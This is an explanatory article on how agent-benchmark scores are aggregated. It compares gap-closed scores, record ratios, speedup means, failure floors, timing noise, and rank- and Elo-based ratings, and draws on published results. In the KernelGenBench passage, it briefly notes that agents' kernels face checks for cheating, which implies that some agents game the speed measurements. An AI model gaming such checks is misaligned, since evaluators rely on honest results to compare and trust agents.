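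Let *d* be the gap closed between the worst and the best baseline. For a metric without an upper limit, the scoring formula simplifies to

$$\frac{3^d-1}{3^d+1}.$$

For a metric with a limit, such as 100% accuracy, it simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\,d^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\log 0.5}{\log u},$$

where *u* is the share of the range from the worst baseline to the limit that the best baseline has already covered. Reaching the limit scores 1. The table gives the scores for three values of *d*:

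| Gap closed between the baselines | No limit | Limit, *u* = 0.25 | Limit, *u* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

On every task, a score of 0.5 on a metric means that the result equals the best human baseline. Other scores are harder to compare across tasks. In these examples, a method halfway between the worst and best baselines can score anywhere from 0.09 to 0.35. The scale is steepest where the best baseline is already close to the limit, on the assumption that further gains there are harder.

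Each task also has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Lyu and colleagues take a weighted mean of the metrics within each setting and then the geometric mean across settings, which for three settings is the cube root of the product. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 gets 0.23, whereas an ordinary mean would give it 0.35. A zero in any setting makes the task's score zero. The researchers chose the geometric mean so that a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing well in another.

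After these steps, the best human method no longer scores exactly 0.5 on a task. Suppose one baseline scores 0.5 and 0.3 in two settings, and another scores 0.3 and 0.5. Each has a geometric mean of 0.39, although the best score in each setting is 0.5. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, the best human baselines average 42.6. Averages by area range from 35.2 in reinforcement learning to 47.6 in structured and causal reasoning.

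Treating 50 as human level therefore underrates the agents. Lyu and colleagues tested five models in 12 areas, which gives 60 area averages for the final submissions. Only one is above 50, but six are above the human average for the same area. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.6 in robotics, where the best human baselines averaged 41.7.

### Ratios to a record or an expert

Sun and colleagues ignore the signs of the agent's value and the best known value when they divide the smaller by the larger. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCO*, apply a closely related formula to eight types of problem, including routes through as many as 10 million cities. They report a gap instead:

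$$\frac{|s-r|}{\max(|s|,|r|)}.$$

When both values have the same sign, this gap equals one minus the score that Sun and colleagues use. Their formula would give a perfect score to an agent with a value of −5 on a task with a best known value of 5. Feng and colleagues avoid this by setting the gap to 100% when the signs differ.

Both formulas also penalize an agent for beating the reference. Applied literally, they would treat B's runtime of 0.1 seconds like a runtime of 40 seconds, since each differs from the 2-second record by a factor of 20. B's mean ratio would then be 0.632, below A's 0.920 and C's 0.739.

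Routing studies usually divide the difference from the best known value by that value alone, so their gaps can exceed 100%. A route twice as long as the best known one has a gap of 100% in those studies and 50% in *FrontierCO*, and a route ten times as long has gaps of 900% and 90%. The definitions nearly agree close to the best known value, where A's 2% gap becomes 1.96% in *FrontierCO*, but readers can't compare large gaps across papers without checking which definition each paper uses.

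This affects how to read the results of LEHD, a neural network that plans routes. Its developers reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark, while Feng and colleagues found average gaps of 10% on their easy instances and 77% on their hard ones. A single route with a 77% gap would be more than four times as long as the best known route. But the average counts each instance without a valid solution as 100%, so it may not describe a typical route.

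On both benchmarks, a score or gap of one half means the value is half the record when higher is better, or twice the record when lower is better. The same score or gap may reflect solutions of different quality on different tasks, since a simple method may get much closer to the record on one task than on another.

The reference values also differ in strength. Feng and colleagues took best known values from the literature and competition leaderboards. When these were missing or outdated, they ran a leading solver for up to two hours, while the methods under test had one hour per instance. A 5% gap to a two-hour result may be easier to achieve than a 5% gap to a record that researchers have been improving for years. Feng and colleagues warn that the size of a gap doesn't directly reflect how difficult an instance is.

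*OR-License* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) compares agents with experts rather than records. Its 31 tasks come from paid consulting projects in areas such as logistics and manufacturing, and each reference is a solution that the client accepted. A ratio makes no sense when one of the values is negative, as a profit can be, so the researchers convert both values to positive numbers before dividing, using a strictly increasing function specific to each task.

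The choice of function affects the ratio. Suppose an expert's plan earns a profit of 100 and an agent's plan loses 20. Adding 200 to both gives 180 / 300, or 0.60, while adding 1,000 gives 980 / 1,100, or 0.89. Both functions are strictly increasing, so either would satisfy the definition. A score of 1 always means that the agent matched the expert, and a higher score that it did better, but a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different tasks.

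Among solutions that met all the constraints, the 11 models averaged between 96.9% and 101.0% of the expert's quality. These similar ratios are weak evidence that the models are about equally good at optimizing. If a simple method already reached 95% on these tasks, a spread of four points would cover most of the available range. The models also produced valid solutions for different sets of tasks, so their averages aren't directly comparable.

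### When progress lies in the fourth decimal

In mathematical construction problems, the values that agents reach can all lie in a narrow range. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaster*, include a task where the agent looks for a set *A* of up to 512 integers that produces many different sums but few different differences. The raw score is the exponent

$$C(A)=\frac{\log(|A+A|/|A|)}{\log(|A-A|/|A|)},$$

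where |*A*| is the number of integers in the set, and |*A* + *A*| and |*A* − *A*| are the numbers of different sums and differences of its members. Zhu and colleagues divide the exponent by 2, which they call the reference upper bound, and report the result as a percentage.

The set {0, 1, 2} has five distinct sums and five distinct differences, so its exponent is 1 and its score is 50%. Any run of consecutive integers has the same exponent and score, so a score of 50% on this task requires no search.

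Zhu and colleagues describe a run that began with an exponent of 1.0598. If we take this as the baseline and the best of the four agents' results as the reference, we can compare their score with gap closed:

| | Exponent | Published score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 1.0598 | 52.99% | 0 |
| OpenHands | 1.0786 | 53.93% | 0.31 |
| OpenClaw | 1.1100 | 55.50% | 0.82 |
| Codex | 1.1120 | 55.60% | 0.86 |
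| EvoMaster | 1.1207 | 56.04% | 1 |

OpenHands made less than a third of EvoMaster's progress from this starting point, but its published score is only 2.1 points lower. Zhu and colleagues then average this score with those from nine other benchmarks, so that difference changes the overall average by only 0.2 points. On BrowseComp, a web search test where the agents' scores range from 25.8% to 74.3%, the difference between the best and worst agent changes the overall average by 4.8 points. Dividing by 2 therefore gives the construction task very little influence on the average, even though all ten benchmarks are formally weighted equally.

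Gap closed fixes this only if the baseline is close to the values that agents reach. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) test their open-source system on packing 26 circles into a unit square. The radii in its best packing sum to 2.63598, compared with 2.63586 for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. With a baseline of 2.00, AlphaEvolve would score 0.9998 on gap closed.

For some of their plots, Assumpção and colleagues use a logarithmic distance,

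$$-\log(M-y+\varepsilon),$$

where *y* is the result, *M* is the highest value in any of their experiments and *ε* is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when *y* equals *M*. The table applies this formula to the best published results, using base-10 logarithms, two possible values of *ε* and 2.63598 as *M*. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve are two other open-source systems.

| System | Sum of radii | Relative gap | Log distance, *ε* = 10⁻⁵ | Log distance, *ε* = 10⁻⁸ |
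|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.61551 | 0.78% | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.62450 | 0.44% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | 0.0046% | 3.89 | 3.92 |
| CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 | 2.63597 | 0.0004% | 4.70 | 5.00 |
| CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder | 2.63598 | 0% | 5.00 | 8.00 |

Ignoring the effect of *ε*, each tenfold reduction in the distance to *M* adds one point. On a linear scale, the step from OpenEvolve to AlphaEvolve is about 95 times as large as the step from AlphaEvolve to the best packing. On the logarithmic scale with *ε* = 10⁻⁵, it is less than twice as large. The logarithmic distance also needs no baseline. If *ε* is converted along with the unit, changing a task's unit shifts every agent's score by the same amount and leaves the differences between agents unchanged.

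As a suite score, however, the logarithmic distance would depend heavily on *ε* and *M*. The two best packings in the table differ by 0.00001, one unit in the last reported decimal place. This difference changes the score by 0.3 points with the larger *ε* and 3 points with the smaller one. If someone found a packing with a sum of 2.63599, the current leader's score would fall from 8 to 5 with the smaller *ε*, while OpenEvolve's would barely change. Assumpção and colleagues avoid these problems because they compare systems by their raw scores and use the logarithmic distance only to make their plots easier to read.

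## Scoring by relative speedup, and which mean to use

When a task's raw score is a running time, designers usually report the agent's speedup over the baseline, the program it started from. If the baseline takes time *B* and the agent's program takes *T*, the speedup is *B*/*T*. Cutting the time from 10 seconds to 2.5 is a speedup of 4, or 4×, and a value below 1× means the agent made the program slower.

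The improvement factor extends this to other objectives. For a raw score *s* and a baseline *b*, it is *b*/*s* when lower is better and *s*/*b* when higher is better. Here are the factors in the three-agent example, along with the factor for matching the best known value:

| Task | A | B | C | Best known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 1.225 | 1.150 | 1.230 | 1.25 |
| Routing | 1.176 | 1.111 | 1.179 | 1.20 |
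| Runtime | 4 | 100 | 1.25 | 5 |

An agent that matched the record packing would get a factor of 1.25, the same as C gets for cutting the runtime from 10 seconds to 8. Packing and routing leave little room for large factors, so the runtime task has most of the influence on any average. Benchmarks that use speedups mostly avoid this mismatch by including only tasks where the goal is a faster program, although a well-tuned program may have as little room for improvement as the packing.

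### What each mean measures

For speedups *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i,\qquad G=\Big(\prod_i s_i\Big)^{1/n},\qquad H=\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/s_i}.$$

The harmonic mean is the overall speedup if every program took equally long before the agent changed it. If each of the *n* programs took an hour, program *i*, with speedup *s*ᵢ, now takes 1/*s*ᵢ hours, and the whole set takes the sum of these times instead of *n* hours. The arithmetic mean is the overall speedup if every program takes equally long afterwards. The geometric mean is the single speedup that, if every program had it, would give the same product of speedups, so doubling any one program's speedup always raises the mean by the same proportion. It does not correspond to a total time as the other two means do.

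*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two test cases, one where a program runs at half its original speed and one where it runs at twice that speed. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 1.25×, which looks like an improvement, while the geometric mean is 1×. The harmonic mean is 0.8×, because two one-hour jobs would now take two and a half hours in total.

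In the three-agent example, the means are:

| Mean | A | B | C | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.13 | 34.09 | 1.22 | 16.0 |
| Geometric | 1.79 | 5.04 | 1.22 | 2.8 |
| Harmonic | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

B leads on every mean, but its lead over A shrinks from sixteenfold to 8%. C scores about the same on every mean because its three factors are nearly equal. B's arithmetic mean is almost entirely its runtime factor divided by three. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) chose the geometric mean in *Lessons Learned*, a study of language models that optimize code together, so that one very large speedup could not dominate the average.

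The harmonic mean limits the effect of large speedups even more. B's runtime contributes 1/100 to the sum in the denominator, so even a program that finished instantly, contributing 0, would raise B's harmonic mean only from 1.686 to 1.695. Large speedups still affect the order, though. If B's program took 2 seconds, matching the record, B would still lead A on the arithmetic mean (2.42 to 2.13) and the geometric mean (1.86 to 1.79) but fall behind on the harmonic mean (1.52 to 1.57).

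### The case for the geometric mean, and the reply

Philip Fleming and John Wallace made the best-known argument for the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), which is about comparing computers. Suppose program X takes 1 second on one job and 1,000 seconds on another, while program Y takes 10 and 100. Dividing Y's times by X's gives 10 and 0.1, whose arithmetic mean is 5.05, so Y looks 5.05 times slower. Dividing X's times by Y's gives 0.1 and 10, so X looks 5.05 times slower. With the arithmetic mean, which program looks slower depends on which one we chose as the reference. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

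No other mean avoids this problem in general. Suppose we want a mean *M* that ignores the order of the tasks, returns *c* when every value is *c*, and gives the same answer whether we divide before averaging or after. The last condition also makes *M* of a product equal to the product of the two values of *M*. For two tasks, we then have

$$M(x_1,x_2)^2=M(x_1,x_2)\,M(x_2,x_1)=M(x_1x_2,\,x_1x_2)=x_1x_2,$$

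so *M* must be the square root of the product. The same steps work for any number of tasks.

James Smith replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that a summary of performance should reflect the total time the work takes. Someone who runs both jobs once waits 1,001 seconds with X and 110 seconds with Y, so Y is 9.1 times as fast, even though the two have the same geometric mean. Their total times are equal only for someone who runs the short job 100 times for every run of the long one, which takes 1,100 seconds with either program. If a user's mix of jobs is known, a total weighted by how often each job runs shows which program is faster for that user, which the geometric mean can't do.

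A benchmark of unrelated programs rarely has such a mix. Its designers choose the size of each input, and a program with a larger input would take up more of the total running time. Adding up the running times would therefore weight the programs accidentally, as the raw mean does, even though all the scores are in seconds. The equal-weight harmonic mean avoids this by treating every program as if it took equally long before optimization.

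The harmonic mean still depends on the choice of baseline. If the runtime baseline in the example were 40 seconds instead of 10, A would lead B by 1.74 to 1.69. Both programs would save nearly all of the original time, so the differences on packing and routing would determine the ranking. B's geometric mean would remain 2.8 times A's, because a new baseline multiplies every agent's geometric mean by the same amount. This helps a designer who has no principled way to choose the starting program.

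### Speedup and time saved on Accelerate Bench

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, give agents 32 scientific programs to speed up, including simulations of molecules, fluids and quantum circuits. An agent has eight hours per task and can test its program on a few public inputs. A separate verifier then rebuilds the program, checks its output on private inputs and times it against the original. The reward for a correct program is the share of the running time that it saves,

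$$r=\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{T}{B}\right),$$

and an incorrect program gets 0. The main score is the mean reward over the 32 tasks. It looks quite different from an average speedup, but it produces the same ranking as the harmonic mean.

To see why, let *s*\* be the speedup of a correct program that is faster than the baseline, and 1 in every other case. Then *r* = 1 − 1/*s*\* on every task. Averaging both sides gives

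$$\bar r = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{s_i^*}=1-\frac{1}{H},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\bar r}.$$

A mean saving of 50% corresponds to a harmonic mean of 2×, and a mean saving of 75% to 4×. Since *H* rises whenever the mean saving rises, publishing both would add no information about the order. The geometric mean can give a different order, as it did in both versions of the benchmark. Here are some of the results, with the harmonic means calculated from the identity:

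| Version | Agent's model | Mean saving | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 40.3% | 1.68 | 2.11 |
| 1.0 | Hy4-Preview | 36.5% | 1.57 | 2.13 |
| 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 |
| 1.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| 1.1 | Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74 | 2.47 |

In version 1.0, GPT-6 Astra led on the main score, but Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean. Hy4-Preview comes from Tencent, where most of the benchmark's developers work. One task, a program that solves a large system of equations, shows how the two rankings can differ. Astra cut the program's running time by 97% and Hy4-Preview cut it by 99%. That difference of 2 percentage points adds only 0.06 points to the mean saving over 32 tasks. But Hy4-Preview's program was between 1.7 and 3.1 times as fast as Astra's, allowing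 for rounding, and that full factor enters the geometric mean.

Liu and colleagues also compared seven scoring rules on the version 1.0 results. Astra stayed first under six of them, including the mean saving and several rules that cap the logarithm of the speedup. Hy4-Preview came first only under the uncapped logarithm, which gives the same order as the geometric mean. Two tasks, the equation solver and a text generator, supplied 22% of all points under the mean saving and 38% under the uncapped logarithm.

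Version 1.1 revised the task statements and fixed problems in the verifier, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 27. But Opus made five programs at least ten times as fast, compared with Sonnet's four. Opus ranked first on the geometric mean, even though Anthropic's safety system stopped three of its runs, which counted as failures. Kimi K3 ranks seventh of 16 on the mean saving but third on the geometric mean.

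Neither measure corrects for a baseline that was easy to improve. In the molecular simulation program GROMACS, changing two build settings and none of the source code gave a speedup of 2.23×. Astra's three runs on this task reached 2.18× to 2.21×. GROMACS was the only program where Liu and colleagues found that settings alone gave more than 1.25×. When they used the best fixed settings as the baseline for every task, each agent's mean saving fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and GLM-5.3 moved ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

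### How a few slow programs can decide a harmonic mean

On Accelerate Bench, each task adds between 0 and 1 to the sum of 1/*s*\*, so no task can move the mean saving by more than 1/32. This limit comes from counting slower and failed programs as 1×. Without such a floor, a harmonic mean can depend almost entirely on the worst results.

SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents speed up code in public software projects. It divides the agent's speedup by that of a human expert's change to the same code, so a ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert. It raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, then takes the harmonic mean of the ratios. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the leaderboard.

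In the harmonic mean, a task where the agent matches the expert's speedup adds 1 to the denominator. A task where the agent doubles the expert's speedup adds 0.5, and no task can add less than 0. A task with a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000, about twice the total from 498 tasks where the agent matches the expert. The benchmark treats an incorrect change as no change, so the penalty for a failure depends on the expert's speedup. If the expert made the code 100 times as fast, a failed attempt has a ratio of 0.01 and adds 100.

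For the eight agents that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up a third. Matching the expert on that task alone would have raised the agent's suite score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

To see how much the ranking depends on such tasks, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. These are the results for the top four agents on the official score, all of which use models that are now old:

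| Model | Official score | Official rank | Score with minimum 0.5 | New rank | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.904 | 3 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 0.867 | 5 | 0.950 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 0.952 | 1 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 0.944 | 2 | 1.004 |

On a typical task, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as the expert, yet its official score was 0.155. Reading this as "15.5% of expert performance" would greatly underestimate the agent's usual performance. A heavy penalty makes sense if a single very slow program would do serious harm, but the value of 0.001 still needs a justification because it determines how large the penalty can get.

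Dividing by an expert's speedup also changes the weights of a harmonic mean. Liu and colleagues did something similar with their version 1.0 results, dividing each speedup by the best any agent had achieved on the task. Hy4-Preview then passed Astra, and Kimi K3 fell from 11th to last of 12. Kimi K3 had failed on the equation solver, where the best speedup was 89×, and this failure accounted for about 59% of the denominator of its harmonic mean. A geometric mean would have kept the original order, because the division would have lowered every agent's geometric mean by the same factor.

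### Counting failures as 1×, or leaving them out

Suppose an agent doubles the speed of half the programs and halves the speed of the rest. Its geometric mean speedup is 1×, but counting slowdowns as 1× raises it to 1.41×. The usual justification is that a user can keep the old program when the new one is slower, which is reasonable if the user times both before choosing. Counting an incorrect program as 1× requires the stronger assumption that the user notices the error and goes back to the original.

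This convention works badly when most correct solutions are slower than the reference. Zang and colleagues ask agents to write kernels, small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor or similar chip. The 210 operations in the main test already have implementations, some of them in NVIDIA's heavily tuned library cuBLAS, and the agents' kernels are often slower. Zang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the speedups over each operation's test cases, and then over the operations the agent solved.

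Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87% of the operations and had a mean speedup of 0.78×. AutoKernel with Qwen3.5-27b, a much smaller model, solved 47% and had the highest mean, 1.02×. Its mean leaves out the 53% of operations where AutoKernel produced no correct kernel, and these may well have been the hardest.

Counting failures as 1× wouldn't help, because Claude Code's mean would rise only to 0.81×, while an agent that failed every task would get exactly 1×. If each failure counted as less than about 0.57×, Claude Code would rank above AutoKernel. Their order therefore depends on how bad a missing kernel is compared with a slow one, which can't be determined by timing the correct kernels.

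Zang and colleagues warn that their speedups don't rank the agents, since each average covers a different set of operations. For example, on operations from vLLM, a program for running language models, Claude Code and OpenCode both had a mean speedup of 1.23× with the model GLM-5.0. On the operations that both solved, OpenCode reached 1.12× and Claude Code 0.84×. The second comparison included kernels that had not yet gone through the benchmark's checks for cheating, but those checks caught few cases on vLLM operations.

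*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar geometric mean over solved tasks in a suite of 722 kernels, and also reports the share of tasks solved. To test whether a change to an agent helps, it compares speeds only on the kernels that the agent solves both with and without the change, and separately reports how many kernels the agent solves in only one of the two cases. This comparison keeps correctness and speed apart, but it does not produce a single suite score.

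### Timing noise

A program's running time varies from run to run, and varies more between machines. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by rerunning the reference solutions (changes that people made to speed up the code) from three benchmarks, including SWE-fficiency, three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Median change in running time | Median standard deviation across reruns | Faster than the original in all 12 reruns |
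|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.2% | 3.8 points | 91 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.4 points | 48 of 140 |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.0% | 2.4 points | 470 of 498 |

SWE-Perf had the least noise of the three, but its reference solutions barely changed the running time, so small variations could turn a speedup into a slowdown. When the researchers applied each benchmark's own rule for accepting a task, only 39 GSO tasks, 11 SWE-Perf tasks and 411 SWE-fficiency tasks met it in every rerun.

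When slowdowns count as 1×, noise also pushes scores upwards, because an unchanged program earns credit if it happens to run 1% faster but loses nothing if it happens to run 1% slower. Liu and colleagues submitted the 32 original programs to their own verifier, which measured speedups between 0.923× and 1.017×. The mean saving was 0.40% rather than zero. That is too small to matter for the leading agents, but it could reorder agents with nearly equal scores.

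To keep chance differences from systematically raising the average, Budanaz and colleagues run the baseline and the agent's program several times on each input and apply a statistical test. If the difference isn't significant, the speedup counts as 1×. A significant slowdown counts below 1×.

Very fast programs are harder to time than slow ones because a small delay is a larger share of a short run. In one set of repeated timings of the equation solver, Liu and colleagues found that an optimized program's runtime typically varied by 34% on a given input, compared with 3.5% for the original. In the three-agent example, a delay of 0.05 seconds would increase B's 0.1-second runtime to 0.15 seconds. B's arithmetic mean would fall from 34.1 to 23.0 and its geometric mean from 5.04 to 4.40, while its harmonic mean would stay at about 1.68.

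The baseline's speed can also change with the machine. Budanaz and colleagues retested the agents' C programs on a second machine, leaving out those written for the first machine's processor. The geometric mean of the speedups was 1.6 times as high there, because the agents' programs used its 72 processor cores better than the baseline did. The kernels with the largest speedups were mostly the same on both machines.

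### Variation between runs of the same agent

An agent may also find a different solution each time it attempts a task. To separate this variation from timing noise, Liu and colleagues retimed and rechecked finished programs without running the agents again. The standard deviation of GPT-6 Astra's mean saving was 1.5 points across these repeats and 2.5 points across three full runs of the agent. For Hy4-Preview, the figures were 1.6 and 4.4 points. Some of the variation between repeats came from correctness rather than speed, since 10 of 173 programs passed the checks in one repeat and failed in the other.

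Budanaz and colleagues ran two models 20 times on each of four kernels under identical conditions. On one kernel, Qwen3.8-27B used four different algorithms, and its speedups ranged from 0.51× to 100×. On another, where the baseline already ran in parallel and left less to restructure, the results hardly varied.

The choice of mean determines how much such luck affects the suite score. In a suite of 40 kernels, getting 100× instead of 0.51× on one kernel would add about 2.5 to the arithmetic mean, which could more than double it, but would raise the geometric mean by only 14%. Even so, Budanaz and colleagues estimate that one run on each of 40 kernels can reliably detect a difference between two setups only if one is at least 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the other. Hy4-Preview leads Astra by about 1% on the geometric mean, 2.13× to 2.11×.

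## Ranks and Elo-style ratings among agents

Percentiles, gaps and speedups compare an agent with an outside reference, such as human contestants, a record or a starting program. A designer who has none of these can compare the agents with each other, which only requires knowing which of two agents did better on each task.

The simplest way is to average ranks. The best agent on a task gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied agents share the mean of their places. Here are the ranks in the three-agent example:

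| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Routing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Runtime | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

C comes first, although A beat it on mean percentile, mean ratio and mean gap closed.

The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, gives an agent one point for every agent it beats on every task. An agent with rank *k* among *m* agents beats *m* − *k* of them, so over *T* tasks its points *W* and its average rank *r̄* are related by

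$$W = T\,(m-\bar r).$$

The Borda count therefore always produces the same order as the average rank. So does the win rate, which is the points divided by the number of comparisons. C has 4 wins out of 6, A has 3 and B has 2.

Like percentiles, ranks need no unit, baseline or best known value, and one huge score can't dominate them. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) tested this robustness by simulating scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, then replacing the scores on some tasks with ones that reversed the true order. Depending on how far apart the systems were, two to five such tasks were enough to mostly reverse the ranking by mean score. It took 10 or 11 to do the same to a version of the Borda count. The reversed scores were usually also more spread out than the genuine ones, which gives them extra weight in a mean but not in a ranking.

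Ranks also ignore the size of a difference, a drawback they share with percentiles. C's leads of 0.01 in radius and 2 units in distance each count as much as A's 5.5-second lead in runtime.

### A benchmark with nine units

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark where agents modify a program that trains a small language model. In each of nine tasks, the agent tries to reduce one quantity, such as the number of parameters, the training time or the memory per request, without making the model's predictions much worse. The benchmark combines the nine results into Elo ratings by comparing pairs of harnesses. Here are the published ratings for the harnesses run with Claude Opus 5, plus TPE, a standard search method that uses no language model. The average ranks come from the published raw results.

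| Harness | Average rank | Published Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | 2.00 | 1,729 |
| Sequential Search | 2.78 | 1,688 |
| Arbor | 3.28 | 1,632 |
| GEAR | 3.28 | 1,622 |
| Beam Search | 4.50 | 1,439 |
| Heuresis | 5.17 | 1,350 |
| TPE | 7.00 | 1,039 |

Sequential Search reduced the memory per request to 1 KiB, while AutoScientists reduced it to 58 KiB. In a ranking, this counts as a single win. On the geometric mean of the nine improvement factors, the memory result would put Sequential Search 34% ahead of AutoScientists. Without the memory task, AutoScientists would be 20% ahead. Ranking limits how much the 1 KiB result affects the overall score, which is useful if the result came from a quirk in how the benchmark measures memory, but hides the size of the improvement if it was a real breakthrough.

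### The Bradley-Terry model

ALE-Bench uses an Elo-like scale to place an agent among human contestants. The same scale works with agents as the only opponents. If agents *i* and *j* have ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model fits this formula to all the results at once. The fitted ratings make each agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Only differences between ratings matter, so the designer can set one rating freely. If A is set to 1,000 in the example, C's rating is 1,081 and B's is 919. The model predicts that C would beat A on about 61% of similar tasks.

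If every agent meets every other on every task, Bradley-Terry must rank the agents in the same order as the average rank. To see why, count each agent as also meeting itself once per task, with a probability of one half. The fitted ratings then satisfy

$$\sum_{j}P_{ij}=\frac{W_i}{T}+\frac12.$$

The left side is the same increasing function of *r*ᵢ for every agent, so more wins always mean a higher rating. The model is more useful when some results are missing, because it accounts for which opponents an agent faced.

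Two details in the table suggest that Chen and colleagues use something other than this plain model. TPE lost all its comparisons, and the plain model has no finite rating for an agent with no wins. Arbor and GEAR have the same number of wins, counting ties as half, but their published ratings differ by 10 points.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bradley-Terry ratings to study how agents improve as they use more tokens. The paper uses ratings because equal gains in raw score need not mean equal progress. In packing 26 circles, for example, a gain of 0.001 in the sum of radii set a record.

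They also prove a result that gives rating differences a concrete meaning. Suppose one copy of an agent makes *n* independent attempts at a task, another makes *m*, and each keeps its best. The best of all *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first copy wins with odds of *n* to *m*. That corresponds to a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

points. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points on any task, whatever its unit, as long as exact ties don't occur. C's lead of 81 points over A is what an agent would gain from 1.6 times as many attempts. Liu and colleagues compared four agents with this standard on 14 tasks. Several of the agents initially gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below that rate by 100 million tokens.

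Ratings from separate fits aren't comparable, because each fit has its own arbitrary zero point. Chen and colleagues also ran the harnesses with GPT-6 Astra and rated those runs separately. GEAR with Astra got 1,835, which is 106 points more than AutoScientists got with Claude Opus 5. But in the raw results, AutoScientists with Opus beat GEAR with Astra on six of the nine tasks, lost on two and tied on one.

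### Two new agents change the order of the old ones

Suppose two weaker agents join the example. D has a sum of radii of 2.20, a distance of 1,100 and a runtime of 5 seconds. E has 2.10, 1,150 and 6 seconds. Both lose to A, B and C on packing and routing, but both beat C on runtime.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on packing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on routing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
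| Rank on runtime | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| Wins out of 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry rating | 1,000 | 937 | 937 | 687 | 436 |

A now ranks first and C ties with B for second, although none of the three changed its solutions. C is still last on runtime, but last place is now fifth instead of third. The Bradley-Terry ratings also reverse, from an 81-point lead for C to a 63-point lead for A. The Bradley-Terry model now gives A a 59% chance of beating C, even though C still wins two of their three comparisons. It describes each agent by a single number, so it can't represent an agent that is excellent at two tasks and poor at the third. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) makes the related point that Elo uses only who won, not any information about the task.

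A's developer could exploit this by entering two slightly worse copies of A, which would finish just behind it on every task. C would again drop to fifth on runtime, and its average rank would worsen to 2.33, while A's average rank would stay at 2.00. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* describes rating methods based on game theory and designed to ignore such copies.

The results of Chen and colleagues also depend on which agents are compared. Arbor and GEAR have the same average rank, but removing Sequential Search would put GEAR ahead, and removing Beam Search would put Arbor ahead.

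### Elo ratings that depend on the order of matches

The original Elo system updates ratings after each match instead of fitting all results together. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for evaluating AI answers to scientific questions, gives the usual rule:

$$R_i' = R_i + K\,(S-P_{ij}).$$

*S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one result can change the rating. A win against a stronger opponent earns more points than a win against a weaker one.

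Suppose all five agents start at 1,000, *K* is 40, and the designer updates the ratings after each task, using the ratings from before that task. The outcome depends on which task comes first:

| Order of tasks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, routing, runtime | 1,091 | 1,080 | 1,023 |
| Runtime, packing, routing | 1,090 | 1,042 | 1,096 |

A leads if runtime comes last, and C leads if runtime comes first. Later results have more influence because they partly overwrite earlier ones. The choice of *K* can also change the leader, since with a *K* of 32, A would beat C by one point even with runtime first.

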